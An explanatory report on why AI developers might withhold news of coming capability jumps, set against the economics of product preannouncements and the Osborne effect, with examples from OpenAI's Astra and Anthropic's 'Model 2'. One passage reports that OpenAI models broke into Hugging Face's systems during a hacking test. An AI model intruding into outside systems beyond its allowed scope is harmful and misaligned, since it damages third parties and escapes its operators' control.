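# Why AI companies may hide coming capability jumps, and what that means for disclosure rules

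## What is an imminent capability jump, and who learns of it first?

A company that builds frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far) learns how good its next model is well before its customers do, because its staff train it, test it and often work with it for weeks or months before anyone outside can buy it. If the new model is far better than the one on sale, the company has to decide whom to tell and when. Early notice would help governments and the people who defend computer networks prepare, but it could also cost the company money, because customers who hear that a better model is coming may stop paying for the current one.

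OpenAI faced that decision in August 2026, when its leading model on sale was GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff tested an unfinished successor, Astra, over a few days and concluded on the night of 6 August that they could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Sol was one level lower, at High. OpenAI published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without test scores or a release date.

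OpenAI published the first scores on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and most of the rest on 3 September, when it launched Astra. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a newer version, which OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months in case the models had seen the older ones in training, Sol scored 5.5% and Astra 39.0%. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model finds its way around unfamiliar environments, Sol scored 17.8% and Astra 99.9%. OpenAI may not have had all these scores on 6 August, but it had some of them more than three weeks before a business considering a contract for Sol could see any.

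A capability jump is an improvement over the models on sale that is large enough to change what users, rivals or attackers can do. It is imminent when the developer already has evidence of it and expects to release the model within weeks or a few months. Both parts of this definition are imprecise. Astra beat Sol by a wide margin at hacking but only barely on some broader measures. OpenAI reported scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. A security team and a firm that mostly summarises documents could therefore disagree about whether the launch was a jump.

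Developers can be unsure too. In August 2026, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that it had an internal "Model 2" that was apparently more powerful than its top model, Mythos 5. The step up was smaller than the one that had produced Claude Mythos Preview earlier that year. Anthropic's staff admitted they were less confident in their assessment than in previous ones because their most concrete tests no longer showed gains, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

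### From training to launch

At first only the developer's staff know that a model is in training, and the company has reason to keep this secret. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026) class news of a training run, if it comes out well before release, as sensitive business information that competitors could use. Sometimes outsiders find out by accident. During a hacking test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named and has since deactivated, and that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

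Test results arrive while a model is still training, so there is no single day when the model is finished and its capabilities are known. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" that Astra met the Critical threshold to a firm finding that it did. At this stage, only the testers, the safety staff and the executives who would have to act know about the results. News of Astra soon spread beyond this group. OpenAI gave the story first to Axios, a news site, and a White House official said that the company had voluntarily told the administration of its plans to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

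The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, describes how OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests (checks that it behaves as intended), kept it to a restricted group for an initial period, and only then opened it more widely to staff as a coding agent. By this stage many employees know from daily work how much better the new model is. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding and for generating data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the public learned of it on 14 August, from a risk report that covered the period to 15 July. Outsiders were therefore probably at least a month behind.

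Public releases may fall further behind the models companies use internally. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what AI companies would do with models good enough to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would keep the big model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it (trained on its outputs). Twenty opinions are limited evidence, but if companies do keep these models internal, outsiders will learn less and less from launch dates about what already exists. A warning at launch would also come late. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. *AI Behind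 Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies give selected government bodies a system card before internal use begins.

At present, most of what governments learn comes later, from testing before a launch. The main tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that has completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. Every major American developer takes part voluntarily, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary framework under which officials may vet a model for up to 30 days before its public release. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other governments may see less. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic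 could withhold new AI models* (2026) relays reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market, as Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes.

A "trusted partner" programme also gives some corporate customers the most advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI printed praise from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and from the trading firm Jane Street. Both had already tried the model on their own work, so they knew how good it was before other buyers did.

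A model's launch can happen in stages and overlap with work on the next version. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to get access over the following days. It published the prices, scores and system card together. Six days before the release, OpenAI had restarted a large training run that it had paused, as part of its work on future versions of Astra, so the next improvement was under way before the public could buy the current one.

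### Telling, hinting and denying

The Osborne effect occurs when buyers delay or cancel purchases of a current product because they learn that a better one is coming. It is named after Osborne Computer, whose founder promoted new machines in 1983 before he could ship them. The firm went bankrupt that year, and people still disagree about how much the early promotion contributed.

A preannouncement is a company's public statement about a product before anyone can buy it. OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September were preannouncements, even though their subject was safety. Advance notice is information about a coming model that a regulator or the public receives before release. If the notice is confidential, customers may never see it. A standstill is a period after notice during which the company may not release the model. The 30 days in the American framework are not a standstill, because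 companies join the review by choice and, as Constantin points out, the framework expressly says that it does not require official approval before release.

Companies can conceal a coming capability jump in several ways, some much more misleading than others. The simplest is to say nothing, as Anthropic did publicly about Model 2 until mid-August. A company can also hint that something is coming without saying how good it is or when it will arrive. OpenAI's August post was quite specific about the danger, but a buyer could learn from it only that Astra brought "significant advancements" in coding and was on its way. Or a company can announce the product and delay a specific fact. On 1 September OpenAI said Astra would be available "soon" and held the fuller test results for the system card, which came out two days later.

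A company makes a false denial when a customer asks whether a better model is close and it says no, despite having test results that show one is. Economists use the term strategic nondisclosure for withholding true information because revealing it would do the holder more harm than good. The term covers silence, hints and delay, but not lying. An argument for letting a company keep a launch date to itself does not justify a false denial.

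### Four audiences for the same news

Customers who can put off a purchase or a renewal have some reason to do so when a better model is near. Rivals can respond by bringing forward a launch or putting more computing power into research. Charnock and colleagues worry that public evidence of one developer shifting its computers towards internal use would push the others to do the same. Investors are buying a share of future earnings, so news that leads customers to delay buying this month may still raise the company's value, at least until the company misses a promised date.

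In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). That same month Anthropic took two new models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Some of the president's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's technology council, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and effectively said that he had built a cyber weapon, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Another developer could reasonably conclude that being candid with officials invites more scrutiny.

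A company cannot easily inform one of these groups without informing the others. A public statement meant for security researchers also reaches customers and competitors the same day.

### Three claims that need separate tests

People who say that AI companies hide capability jumps to protect their sales, and that disclosure rules have to allow for this, are making three claims at once:

1. Early news of a better model costs the company sales of the current one.
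2. Companies stay silent for that reason.
3. A rule requiring advance notice must therefore be designed around the lost sales.

Managers may stay silent about a coming release because they fear an Osborne effect, even when early news would not have led buyers to delay their purchases. ChatGPT's paying subscribers, for example, got Astra within their existing allowances, so they had little to gain by holding off on buying in August. An executive who knew the Osborne story well might still have kept quiet.

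Companies may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to sales. Charnock and colleagues write that a developer might hesitate to disclose because rivals could learn its research plans, attackers could learn about its safeguards, or weak internal practices could embarrass it. Their reasons don't include customers putting off buying the current model. So a researcher could find companies saying nothing about their best models without finding any Osborne effect.

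Fear for safety is another motive, but it gives a company more reason to withhold a model than to hide that the model exists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources worried that the power of AI is outrunning human control. A company with that worry can keep a model off the market and still tell everyone about it. OpenAI did roughly this in August when it slowed Astra down and announced that it was coming. A company mainly worried about sales of Sol would presumably have said less. The case is weak evidence, though, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned leaks, the wish to sell and a culture of boasting among the pressures that bring capabilities into the open.

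Even if sales do fall and companies do keep quiet to protect them, the claim about rules needs its own support. Customers don't see a confidential notice to a regulator, so if lost sales were the only problem, confidentiality would mostly solve it. It helps little if the company fears the regulator. Charnock and colleagues concede that private reporting can spare a developer public embarrassment but cannot stop officials from deciding that its internal practices are inadequate.

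## Why can announcing a better product cost a company money?

Early news of a better product reduces a company's sales only if it changes what buyers do, and when it should can be worked out with simple arithmetic. This is clearest for durable products, which people buy once and use for years, such as laptops.

### The buyer's choice

Suppose the laptop on sale costs p dollars and is worth v dollars a month to a buyer who will need a laptop for T months. A better one will arrive in t months, at a price of q, and will be worth w dollars a month. To keep things simple, the buyer can't resell a laptop and has no use for either one after month T. Apart from buying nothing, the buyer has three options:

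- Buying the old laptop now and keeping it gains vT − p.
- Waiting for the new one gains w(T − t) − q.
- Buying the old one now and replacing it when the new one arrives gains vt + w(T − t) − p − q.

Suppose the old and new laptops both cost $1,200, and a buyer who needs a laptop for 36 months values the old one at $50 a month and the new one at $80. The new one comes out in six months. Buying the old one now gives the buyer $1,800 of use, for a net gain of $600. Waiting means six months without a laptop, but the remaining 30 months are worth $2,400, for a net gain of $1,200. Buying both gains only $300. A buyer who knows about the new laptop therefore waits, while one who doesn't buys the old one and ends up $600 worse off.

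The seller gets $1,200 from either buyer. Someone who already owns the old laptop won't replace it in month six, because the new one costs $1,200 and would add $900 in value ($30 a month for the remaining 30 months). So the announcement only delays the sale by six months.

If the new laptop costs $800 instead, someone who owns the old laptop buys it, because the upgrade is still worth $900 to them.

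| What the buyer does | Buyer's gain, new laptop at $1,200 | Seller receives | Buyer's gain, new laptop at $800 | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only the old laptop | $600 | $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Waits for the new one | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Buys both | $300 | $2,400 | $700 | $2,000 |

The uninformed buyer pays $1,200 now and $800 later, while the informed buyer waits and pays only the $800. By keeping quiet, the seller takes in $1,200 more. The buyer is $900 worse off rather than $1,200, because six months with the old laptop were worth $300 to them. If that laptop cost more than $300 to make, the buyer and seller together are worse off for the sale.

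The two cases differ in whether someone who owns the old product would still buy the new one, that is, whether (w − v)(T − t) is greater than q. If they would, early news can make the seller lose one of two sales; otherwise, it delays a sale.

### Delayed sales and lost sales

Delayed sales can leave a company short of cash even if every customer eventually buys, because it still has bills to pay while they wait. Suppose it normally sells 1,000 laptops a month at $1,200 each and spends $400,000 a month on wages and rent. If every customer waits six months, the company loses only some interest on each sale, but it needs $2.4 million in cash to cover those expenses in the meantime. A rich company can borrow the money or draw on savings, but a small one may fail before the new laptop is ready.

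Unsold stock makes this worse. On the day of the announcement, an informed buyer would choose the old laptop over waiting only if its price fell to $600 or less. That figure drops by $50 a month and reaches $300 when the new laptop arrives at $1,200. If the new one costs $800, the old one can't compete on launch day even at a price of zero. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Successful Strategies for Product Rollovers* describes an ideal changeover in which the old product sells out on the planned launch date and the new one is readily available. An announcement that drives customers away while the company still has plenty of old stock makes that harder to achieve. Customers may also wait for a discount on the old product, and *Analysis of Product Rollover Strategies in the Presence of Strategic Customers* (Liang, Çakanyıldırım and Sethi, 2014) includes this possibility in its model.

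A waiting customer hasn't bought from anyone yet, so a rival has six months to win the sale. The wait can also be longer than the company promised, and the product can disappoint. Ashton-Tate, a software company, announced dBase IV in 1987 as the replacement for its leading database program, dBase III. It came out in late 1988 with many technical problems, and its sales plunged, according to MIT Sloan Management Review.

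Nobody gains when a company goes bankrupt for lack of cash or throws away working laptops, but when a company loses a second sale, its customers keep most of the money it loses.

Suppose the seller can change the old laptop's price after announcing the $800 model. An informed buyer will pay up to $300 for the old laptop, the value of using it for six months, and then buy the new one. The seller receives $1,100 and the buyer gains $1,600. If the seller stays silent, the buyer buys the same two laptops on the same dates, but the seller receives $2,000 and the buyer gains $700. Silence therefore moves $900 from the buyer to the seller. A seller asking for protection from the Osborne effect may want help with a cash shortage, or permission to keep charging a price people wouldn't pay if they knew about the new model.

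### When is waiting worth it?

If the two products cost the same, waiting is better than buying now as long as the delay is shorter than T(1 − v/w), which is 13.5 months in the laptop example. That limit would fall to about 3.3 months if the new laptop were worth only 10% more than the current one, at $55 a month, and rise to 18 months if it were worth twice as much. Dhebar (1994), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists, Rational Consumers, and Improving Products*, similarly finds that some of the buyers who care most about quality may postpone if they expect the product to improve in present-value terms, meaning that the improvement is worth more to them than what they lose by getting it later.

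The formula also implies that buyers will wait longer for a product they will use longer. At equal prices, a buyer in the example should wait for at most 37.5% of the time they will need the product. That is over a year for a three-year laptop, but only about three weeks for something that lasts two months, and people will rarely change when they buy for that. Someone who rents by the month, as many AI customers do, has less reason to wait because they can switch when the better product arrives.

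Whether buyers wait also depends on the new laptop's price. When it is six months away, waiting is better for them at any price below $1,800, so an announcement that includes a high enough price may not delay any sales.

Some buyers can't wait because their last computer has just died, and they may lose work or miss deadlines without one. If going without costs them more than an extra $100 a month over the six months, they are better off buying the old laptop now. Others get so much from the product that they will buy both models even if they know the new one is coming, so the seller doesn't need to hide it from them. For example, a designer who earns $250 a month from the old laptop recovers its price before the new one arrives, and will then buy the new one too if the improvement is big enough.

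Kornish (2001), in *Pricing for a Durable-Goods Monopolist Under Rapid Sequential Innovation*, models this for a whole market. Each buyer can buy neither version, only the first, only the second, or both, and values later benefits less than immediate ones. When the seller prices the new version aggressively relative to the old, buyers split by how much they value quality. Those who value it least buy nothing, those in the middle wait for the new version, those at the top buy both, and nobody buys only the old version. An announcement can reduce current sales only to the middle group, so two companies with equally good new products could lose very different amounts depending on how many customers they have in that group.

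### Buyers who suspect an upgrade

Kornish also describes how a seller's interest changes with time. Before a new version launches, the seller wants the current version to look good and the new one less so. Once the new version is on sale, the seller wants it to look good. Buyers can work this out, which limits how much a company can gain from silence.

Economists have studied this problem since 1972, when Ronald Coase pointed out that a monopolist selling durable goods competes with its own later decisions. Waldman (2004), in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets*, explains the version that Jeremy Bulow formalised in 1982. A monopolist sells units in one period and can sell more in the next. Because the first buyers have already paid, it has no reason to care if extra sales lower the value of their units, so it sells too many. The first buyers expect this and pay less. Renting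 solves the problem because the company still owns the older units and bears their loss of value.

Waldman doubts that companies often have this trouble with prices and quantities, since they can commit to them in contracts or build a reputation for keeping prices up. He expects more trouble with research spending and new products, where contracts are much harder to write. For example, a laptop maker could guarantee not to cut its price for a year more easily than it could guarantee not to invent something better.

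*Durable Goods and Product Obsolescence* (Levinthal and Purohit, 1989) models a monopolist whose buyers will pay less for the current product if they expect a better version, because the current one will soon be obsolete. The seller has to weigh the cost of waiting for sales of the new product against the cost of the old one reducing those sales. In the model, the most profitable policy is to phase out the old product if the improvement is modest and to buy back old units if it is large.

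The laptop example suggests how a buy-back can keep informed customers from waiting. In the case where both laptops cost $1,200, an informed buyer does as well by buying both as by waiting if the seller guarantees $900 for the old one in month six, towards the price of the new one. The seller then receives $1,500 instead of $1,200, before counting the cost of making the extra laptop. In effect it has rented out the old laptop for $300. Software companies can do something similar without taking anything back, by giving existing customers a discount. *Upgrades, Tradeins, and Buybacks* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1998) analyses when a monopolist would choose to offer such discounts.

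Levinthal and Purohit also find that the company is better off telling consumers whether a new product is coming, which goes against the case for secrecy. In the $800 example, the seller did much better by hiding the upgrade, but that buyer didn't suspect that anything was coming. Suppose instead that buyers think there is some chance of an $800 upgrade in six months, and that they will buy the old laptop then if no upgrade appears. If they put the chance above one in four, they do better to wait. They will then wait without any announcement, even if the company has no new product coming. A company with no new product would therefore gain from being able to say so.

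Customers may not believe a company that says it has no upgrade coming, because a company that does have one would also like them to think it has none. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) observe in *An Economic Analysis of Product Pre-announcements* that sellers and buyers often have opposing interests about when to buy, which makes it hard for a company to announce products credibly. In their model, announcements still always benefit consumers, even when the company might mislead people about quality, provided there are no network effects (the product doesn't become more useful as more people use it). So a company that keeps quiet to protect its sales can't easily claim that its silence helps customers.

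### How a product nobody can buy changes the ones they can

An announcement can also hurt sales to people who don't intend to wait. *New Product Preannouncement* (Rao and Turut, 2019) starts from experiments on "phantom products", options that people have in mind but can't get. A phantom can change which of the available products people prefer. Someone who needs a laptop today may find a basic model acceptable until they read about next year's, and then pay more for a better one already in the shop.

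In the paper's model, two companies compete, one with a basic product and the other with a better one. Either may be able to develop an even better product and announce it early. After an announcement, one group of buyers waits and the other buys now. Buyers compare each product with a reference quality, the average quality of the products they are considering. The formulas in its *Technical Appendix* (2018) imply that falling short of this reference counts twice as much as exceeding it by the same amount.

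Suppose the basic product has a quality of 0, the better one 10 and the announced one 17. Before the announcement, the average is 5. The basic product falls short of it by 5, which counts double, so it gets a penalty of 10. The better product gets a bonus of 5. The announcement raises the average to 9, so the basic product now has a penalty of 18 and the better one a bonus of 1. Both look worse than before, but the basic one has lost 8 points and the better one 4, so the gap between them has grown from 15 to 19.

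The size of this effect depends on how strongly buyers feel these comparisons. If a buyer's ordinary taste for quality has a weight of 3 and the comparison has a weight of 1, then under the appendix's formulas, the basic seller's profit from people who still buy now falls by about 46%, and the better seller's profit from them rises by about 11%. These weights are only an illustration, but the model's general result is that the shift in the reference helps the seller of the better current product and hurts the seller of the worse one.

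This reverses the model's prediction for the case where announcements don't affect how people judge current products. In that case, the seller of the basic product can have more reason to announce than its rival. It earns a quarter as much as its rival from current sales, so it has less to lose, and its gain from announcing grows with the quality of its new product. With the phantom effect included, the seller of the better product may announce while the basic seller stays silent. The basic seller's gain from announcing can even shrink as its new product improves, because a more impressive new product makes its current one look worse.

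Announcing a better product can hurt a company when people who buy today choose a competitor. Rao and Turut find that some waiting benefits the company, since customers who wait are still in the market when the new product arrives, but the sales lost to competitors can outweigh that benefit. The company could then lose money on the announcement even if every customer who waited came back. The usual account of the Osborne effect instead attributes the loss to the customers who wait.

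A monopolist's customers have no competitor to choose, but the comparison with the announced product still makes the monopolist's current products less appealing. The *Technical Appendix* shows that this always lowers the monopolist's profit in the period before the new product arrives. With competition, the seller of the better product could even gain by announcing something slightly worse than what it already sells, because this would raise the standard by which people judge its rival.

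This argument depends on an assumption about how people form their standards. The experiments that Rao and Turut cite include work on sold-out goods and unavailable job candidates, and business software buyers may think quite differently from shoppers who find a product sold out. Averaging the options is also just one way to model the effect. Buyers who pay little attention to future products, or who judge a product only by whether it does the job, would be less affected. If the model is right, though, a company whose current product trails a competitor's has a reason to keep quiet that the market leader doesn't share. The leader's main concern is that customers will decide to wait.

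## Do buyers of consumer technology wait for announced products?

It is possible to calculate when a buyer should wait for a better product, but real buyers may not hear about the product, believe its launch date or bother to do the calculation. The best-known evidence is a handful of stories about companies whose sales dropped after news of a successor product got out. A few economists have studied purchases statistically, and their results are less dramatic but easier to trust.

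### The fall of Osborne Computer

Osborne Computer began shipping the Osborne 1, a portable computer with a five-inch screen, in July 1981. It sold for $1,795, including about $1,500 worth of software. On 17 April 1983, the company announced a successor with a larger screen, the $2,495 Executive. It filed for bankruptcy less than five months later, on 13 September. According to the legend, customers heard about the Executive and stopped buying the Osborne 1, and the company ran out of money before sales of the new machine could save it.

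People who followed the company at the time support part of this. Ahl (1984), in *Osborne Computer Corporation*, recalled that early in 1983 the company showed the Executive to journalists in locked hotel rooms, on condition that they print nothing before mid-April. As far as Ahl knew, they all complied, but dealers heard about the machine anyway and cancelled orders for the Osborne 1 "in droves". In early April Adam Osborne, the founder, told dealers that he would soon tour with the new machine and that it didn't compete with the old one. By Osborne's own account, all of them cancelled their orders.

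Technologizer's *The machine, the man, and the dawn of the portable computing revolution* (2011) reports that InfoWorld wrote in June that delays to the Executive had hurt sales of the Osborne 1, and that Osborne told the Wall Street Journal in July, "We had an April with no income". In August, an analyst, David Lawrence, called the early announcement a "textbook mistake" in a New York Times report that Kaypro Journal's *Osbourne* reprints.

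Osborne later took back his explanation. In a 1984 memoir he wrote that he had fibbed to the Wall Street Journal to cover up deeper problems, and that the Executive had shipped in the first week of May, about two weeks after the announcement. On that timeline, dealers would hardly have had time to wait. But InfoWorld had linked the weak sales to the Executive a month before the interview in which he says he invented the link. Dealers could also have read in the Wall Street Journal in January that new machines were on the way. Chris Christiansen, an analyst at the Yankee Group, told Computerworld that the company had announced the Executive four months before it planned to ship it, and had then pushed the date back to June.

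Dealers who gave up on the Osborne 1 had other computers to order. The Kaypro II, a cheaper machine of the same type, came out in May 1982 and fixed the small screen and low-capacity disks that annoyed Osborne's customers. Compaq sold a portable that could run programs written for IBM's Personal Computer, which Osborne's machines could not. Kaypro earned $12.9 million on revenues of $75.2 million in the year to August 1983, according to Kaypro Journal's *Kaypro Decline*, so people were still buying portable computers while Osborne's sales dried up. When Osborne went bankrupt, the experts who spoke to the New York Times mostly blamed its failure to foresee how well IBM would do.

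Technologizer argues from this that the legend is wrong, because anyone tired of the Osborne 1 could buy a better computer from someone else straight away. Fischer (2015) goes further in *The Rise and Fall of the Osborne Computer Corporation*, writing that the Osborne effect "did not actually happen". She blames the bankruptcy on manufacturing problems and a power struggle between Osborne and his new chief executive. However, she dates it to spring 1983, several months too early, which leaves much less time for cancelled orders to have hurt the company.

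Competition and the announcement may well have combined to reduce Osborne's sales. In Christiansen's account, dealers first delayed orders so that they could restock with the Executive, then turned to competing products when it was late. Kaypro and Compaq took many of those sales for good.

The company's accounts don't clearly show whether it was failing before it announced anything. It lost $1 million on sales of $66.8 million in the year to November 1982, after Osborne had forecast sales of $250 million and a healthy profit. It then moved the end of its financial year to February, and in April 1983 its estimated loss for that year grew from $1 million to $4 million and then to $8 million. Ahl reports that Jack Melchore, one of its first investors, said much of the extra loss was money that the auditors made the company set aside because they expected the premature announcement to reduce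 its sales.

Another explanation for the company's failure is a costly attempt to use up old circuit boards. Charles Eicher, who used to repair Osborne computers, summarised the account in Osborne's memoir for The Register, warning that his figures might be off. After the switch to the Executive, a vice president found $150,000 worth of finished Osborne 1 boards and decided to build computers with them. The company had no screens, memory, disk drives or cases for them, and its supplier had destroyed the moulds for the cases. The vice president spent $2 million before Osborne stopped the project. John Dvorak, who co-wrote the memoir, confirmed the story.

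It was a terrible decision, but $2 million is too little to explain the bankruptcy. The company owed $45 million when it filed, including $4.5 million to a single group of suppliers, and it had spent much larger sums that year. Investors put in $9 million in April and another $11 million in June. The story also depends on the Osborne 1 having gone out of production, but in early August Osborne told the New York Times that his California plant could make as many of them as before.

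Early news of the Executive very probably did cut orders in the spring of 1983. It's much less clear that the company would have survived without it, because it had little cash and good competitors. The people who cancelled were dealers, who risked being stuck with outdated machines, so they had more reason to react than someone who wanted one computer to use at home.

### Apple's explanation for a weak quarter

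Apple blamed rumours for disappointing phone sales in 2017. *Apple Has an 'iPhone 8' Problem* (Reisinger, 2017) reported that Apple sold 50.8 million iPhones in its latest reported quarter, 1% fewer than a year earlier. iPhone revenue rose 1% to $33.2 billion because the average price went up. Chief executive Tim Cook said he believed there was "a pause in purchases" because reports about future iPhones were appearing earlier and much more often. Apple had not announced any of those phones, but the reports described one with a screen covering nearly the whole front and a price of perhaps $1,000.

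Cook may have been right that customers were waiting for the next phone, but his statement is weak evidence. A chief executive explaining a shortfall would much rather tell investors that than say customers have lost interest or bought a Samsung, partly because it suggests the sales will come back. An analyst at BMO agreed with Cook, but he was looking at the same quarter and the same rumours.

Measuring the pause requires knowing how many iPhones Apple would have sold without the reports. If sales would have matched the previous year's, the reports reduced them by about half a million phones out of 51 million. If sales would have grown by 5%, the reports reduced them by about three million. Strong sales of the next iPhone wouldn't show whether buyers had waited, since a popular new phone would sell well either way.

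Adam Osborne's changing explanations show how unreliable such accounts can be. In July 1983 he blamed the timing of the Executive. In August he told the New York Times that the company was in a seasonal cycle, although Christiansen saw no summer slump at Kaypro or Compaq. A year later, in his memoir, he blamed the banks and the chief executive he had hired.

### DVD players and the DIVX announcement

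Economists have used sales data to test the effect of one announcement. American shops had been selling DVD players for about five months when Circuit City, the country's leading electronics chain, announced a competing system called DIVX on 8 September 1997. A DIVX player would play ordinary DVDs as well as special discs that cost $4 to $5 and worked for 48 hours. Several big film studios that had been unenthusiastic about DVD promised to support DIVX. Anyone who bought a DVD player that autumn therefore risked owning a player for the losing format.

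Circuit City gave no launch date and didn't sell DIVX nationally until September 1998. Long waits like this were common. *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2003) cites a count of 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Only about half shipped within three months of the announcement, and more than a fifth took over nine months.

Dranove and Gandal collected data on manufacturers' shipments of DVD players to dealers from April 1997 to June 2000. They estimated how shipments varied with price, the season, the studios' support for DVD and the share of hit films available on it. Shipments from September to December 1997 were about 20% lower than these factors would predict.

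The timing fits too. Weekly shipments kept rising for four weeks after the announcement, probably because dealers had placed those orders earlier, and then fell until the end of the year. In the same months of 1998, shipments climbed steeply towards Christmas, as electronics sales usually do.

Still, the estimate is imprecise. It is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and economists usually want about two. A 95% range would run from a fall of roughly 40% to a rise of roughly 7%. The results come from one announcement and four months of a new market. That market had also been growing slowly in the summer, before Circuit City's announcement. Dranove and Gandal acknowledge these limits and say only that the data are consistent with a temporary slowdown.

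If there was a slowdown, it ended quickly. In January 1998 Circuit City showed a prototype, put off the wider launch until autumn and began describing DIVX as an extra feature of DVD. Fears of a format war faded, and by 2002 Americans owned more than 12 million DVD players. Circuit City's decision in June 1999 to drop DIVX had no visible effect on DVD sales, but people had been expecting it for weeks.

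DIVX is also an imperfect example of the Osborne effect. Many of the enthusiasts buying DVD players thought DIVX would be worse, and they hesitated because they didn't want a player that the studios might abandon. The company that announced DIVX was trying to slow down someone else's product. The episode is some evidence that news of an unreleased product can delay purchases, but it can't show how much a company loses by announcing its own.

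### Buyers who expect improvements anyway

College students in the United States have to guess whether a new edition will wipe out the resale value of their textbooks. In the late 1990s, a campus bookshop would typically buy a book back at the end of the semester for half the new price if teachers were still using that edition. If the publisher had replaced it, the shop would pay almost nothing. A $78 textbook cost a student $39 after resale if the edition was still in use, but about $78 if it had been replaced. The shelf price barely changed over an edition's life, so students who looked only at that price would have been as willing to buy late in the edition's life as early.

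Chevalier and Goolsbee (2005), in *Are Durable Goods Consumers Forward Looking?*, tested whether textbook buyers think ahead. They used data from 1,698 colleges on sales of economics, biology and psychology textbooks over ten semesters, from 1997 to 2001. They estimated each book's chance of revision from its age and subject, then looked at what share of the students assigned the book bought a new copy.

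In the main estimate, a 1% higher price reduces purchases by 0.9% when there is no chance of a revision and by 3.7% when a revision is certain. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the estimated chance of a revision peaked at about 18% a semester. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Students became almost twice as sensitive to price when a book reached the age at which publishers usually revise, and less sensitive again if it passed that age without being revised. A growing supply of used copies can't explain this rise and fall, because the supply would keep growing as the book got older. Students seem to have given future resale about as much weight as a patient and well-informed buyer would.

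These students couldn't wait, since they needed the book for a course that had already begun. Those who didn't buy a new copy could borrow one, use the library or find a used one. So Chevalier and Goolsbee show that ordinary buyers anticipate a replacement, but not that they postpone purchases because of it. The students also anticipated new editions without an announcement. Publishers revised most introductory textbooks within about three years, and a buyer who knows the usual schedule can guess a good deal about what a company will do before it announces anything.

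Buyers of digital camcorders in the United States had good reason to wait between 2000 and 2006, when the average price fell from $930 to $380 and the average pixel count nearly doubled. *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods* (Gowrisankaran and Rysman, 2009) analysed monthly sales of 343 camcorder models over this period. It compared a model in which households decide each month whether to buy a camcorder or wait for a cheaper and better one with a standard model in which they consider only what is on sale that month. The model with waiting fitted the data far better. The standard model's estimates barely showed that people disliked high prices.

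They then simulated sales as if buyers had believed that camcorders would never improve or get cheaper. Sales would have started much higher and drifted down, whereas real sales began low and grew quickly. Expectations of progress therefore held back many early purchases.

This result depends on the model more than the textbook result does. Gowrisankaran and Rysman assumed that households forecast the market sensibly and found that sales fitted this assumption, but they had no record of what anyone expected. Prices also fell as cameras improved, so their simulation can't separate people waiting for lower prices from people waiting for a better camera.

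### Lost sales, postponed sales and shortages

The camcorder model also gives an idea of how many postponed purchases eventually happen. If every camcorder became 1% more expensive for one month, sales that month would fall by 2.55%, and buyers would make up 44% of the shortfall over the following year. A brief price rise resembles an announcement in that it gives people a reason to buy later.

The result changes when only one product becomes less attractive. For the best-selling Sony model, a one-month price rise and a permanent one have nearly the same effect (2.59% and 2.41%), because most of the buyers it loses buy another camcorder instead of waiting. This resembles what Christiansen described at Osborne, although a very good new product would give customers more reason to wait than the end of a price rise does.

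An early announcement seems mostly to have postponed sales at North Star Computers. Dvorak told The Register that around 1978 the company announced a disk controller that stored twice as much as its current one for the same price, before it had any to ship. Sales of the old controller stopped, and the company nearly went broke rushing to produce the new one, but it survived. Dvorak thinks the legend began there and said he knew of no company that an early announcement had bankrupted. He was recalling events from decades before and gave no sales figures, but the new controller offered what makes waiting most attractive, a large improvement at no extra cost.

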